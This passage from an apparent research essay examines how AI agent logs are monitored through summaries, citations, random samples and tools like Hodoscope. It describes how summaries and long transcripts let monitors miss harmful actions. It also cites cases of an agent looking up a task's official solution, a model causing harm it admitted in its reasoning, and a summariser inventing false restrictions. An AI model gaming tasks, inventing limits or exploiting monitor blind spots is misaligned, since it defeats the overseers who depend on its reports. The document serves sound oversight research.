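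The experiment would take a lot of reviewers' time. Researchers would need about 290 decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of harmful logs investigated, at the 5% significance level.

### Citations, random samples and separate fields

Monitors could read every log in full instead of using summaries, but *Classifier context rot* reports that leading models miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts. It also reports that reminders placed throughout the text help somewhat. Companies will probably keep using summaries for at least some monitoring, so reviewers need a way to check them.

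Citations let a reviewer return to the log and see that an explanation came from the user. But the summarising model selects the citations. If it treats the user's activity as website testing, it will probably cite interactions that look like tests. Reviewers also have to open the citations, and in the process Sumers and colleagues describe, they did so only when the report already looked suspicious. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that could make checking easier by summarising agents' work at three levels, so a person can move from the overall plan to goals and then to individual operations.

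In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers said they rarely watched their agents work. The study also found that relying on quick scans let subtle errors through.

A random sample of raw logs doesn't depend on the summariser's choices, so it can reveal problems that the summary hides, but only if it includes users whose reports look harmless. Anthropic's process randomly sampled logs from users whose reports had already raised suspicion. The sample could therefore correct a report that was too harsh, but was unlikely to expose one that was too lenient.

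Random samples are also inefficient when misconduct is rare. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* actions includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of actions are harmful, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one harmful action, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. If only 0.1% are harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance.

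*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a more efficient way to choose which logged actions to read. The tool summarises every action in general terms, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights kinds of action that are unusually common in one group, such as one model's logs. A reviewer can then open the original action. In three collections of logs, reviewers following the tool's order would have reached the first confirmed case of misconduct after about 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order.

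The method doesn't need a model to decide what is suspicious, which helps because models can accept innocent interpretations too easily. When an agent looked up the official solution to a coding task in the project's history, Claude Opus 4.6 classified this as routine until Zhong and colleagues gave it a report explaining the problem. But the method will miss misconduct that is equally common in every group, so it can't entirely replace random samples.

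The most direct way to handle attribution is to record actions and stated reasons in separate fields. The action field could contain "clicked 400 adverts on 60 websites" and the reason field "user says they are testing their own site". The second summariser would then receive the explanation already marked as a claim. Ordinary software could fill in much of the action field from the record of clicks and commands, leaving less for a model to interpret.

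Missing records would limit this approach. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agent logs usually keep inputs and outputs, but less consistently record an agent's reasoning or permissions. The text under a heading can also be wrong. Chu tried a handoff template with a section for approvals, including the exact answer to each request, and 5.9% of Qwen3-8B's summaries still contained a false restriction. The estimate for the ordinary prompt was about 7.4%, and with only 237 summaries, the difference is too small to show a clear benefit.

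Hiding the stated reasons from the monitor would be a mistake, despite the result for the simulation claim. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the actions and results alone did not trigger the monitor, and it would probably not have raised an alarm if the model hadn't acknowledged in its reasoning that it was causing harm. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasons, and to investigate if either run raised an alarm. That would have caught both incidents, but it would cost more and produce more false alarms for the people who read the flagged transcripts.
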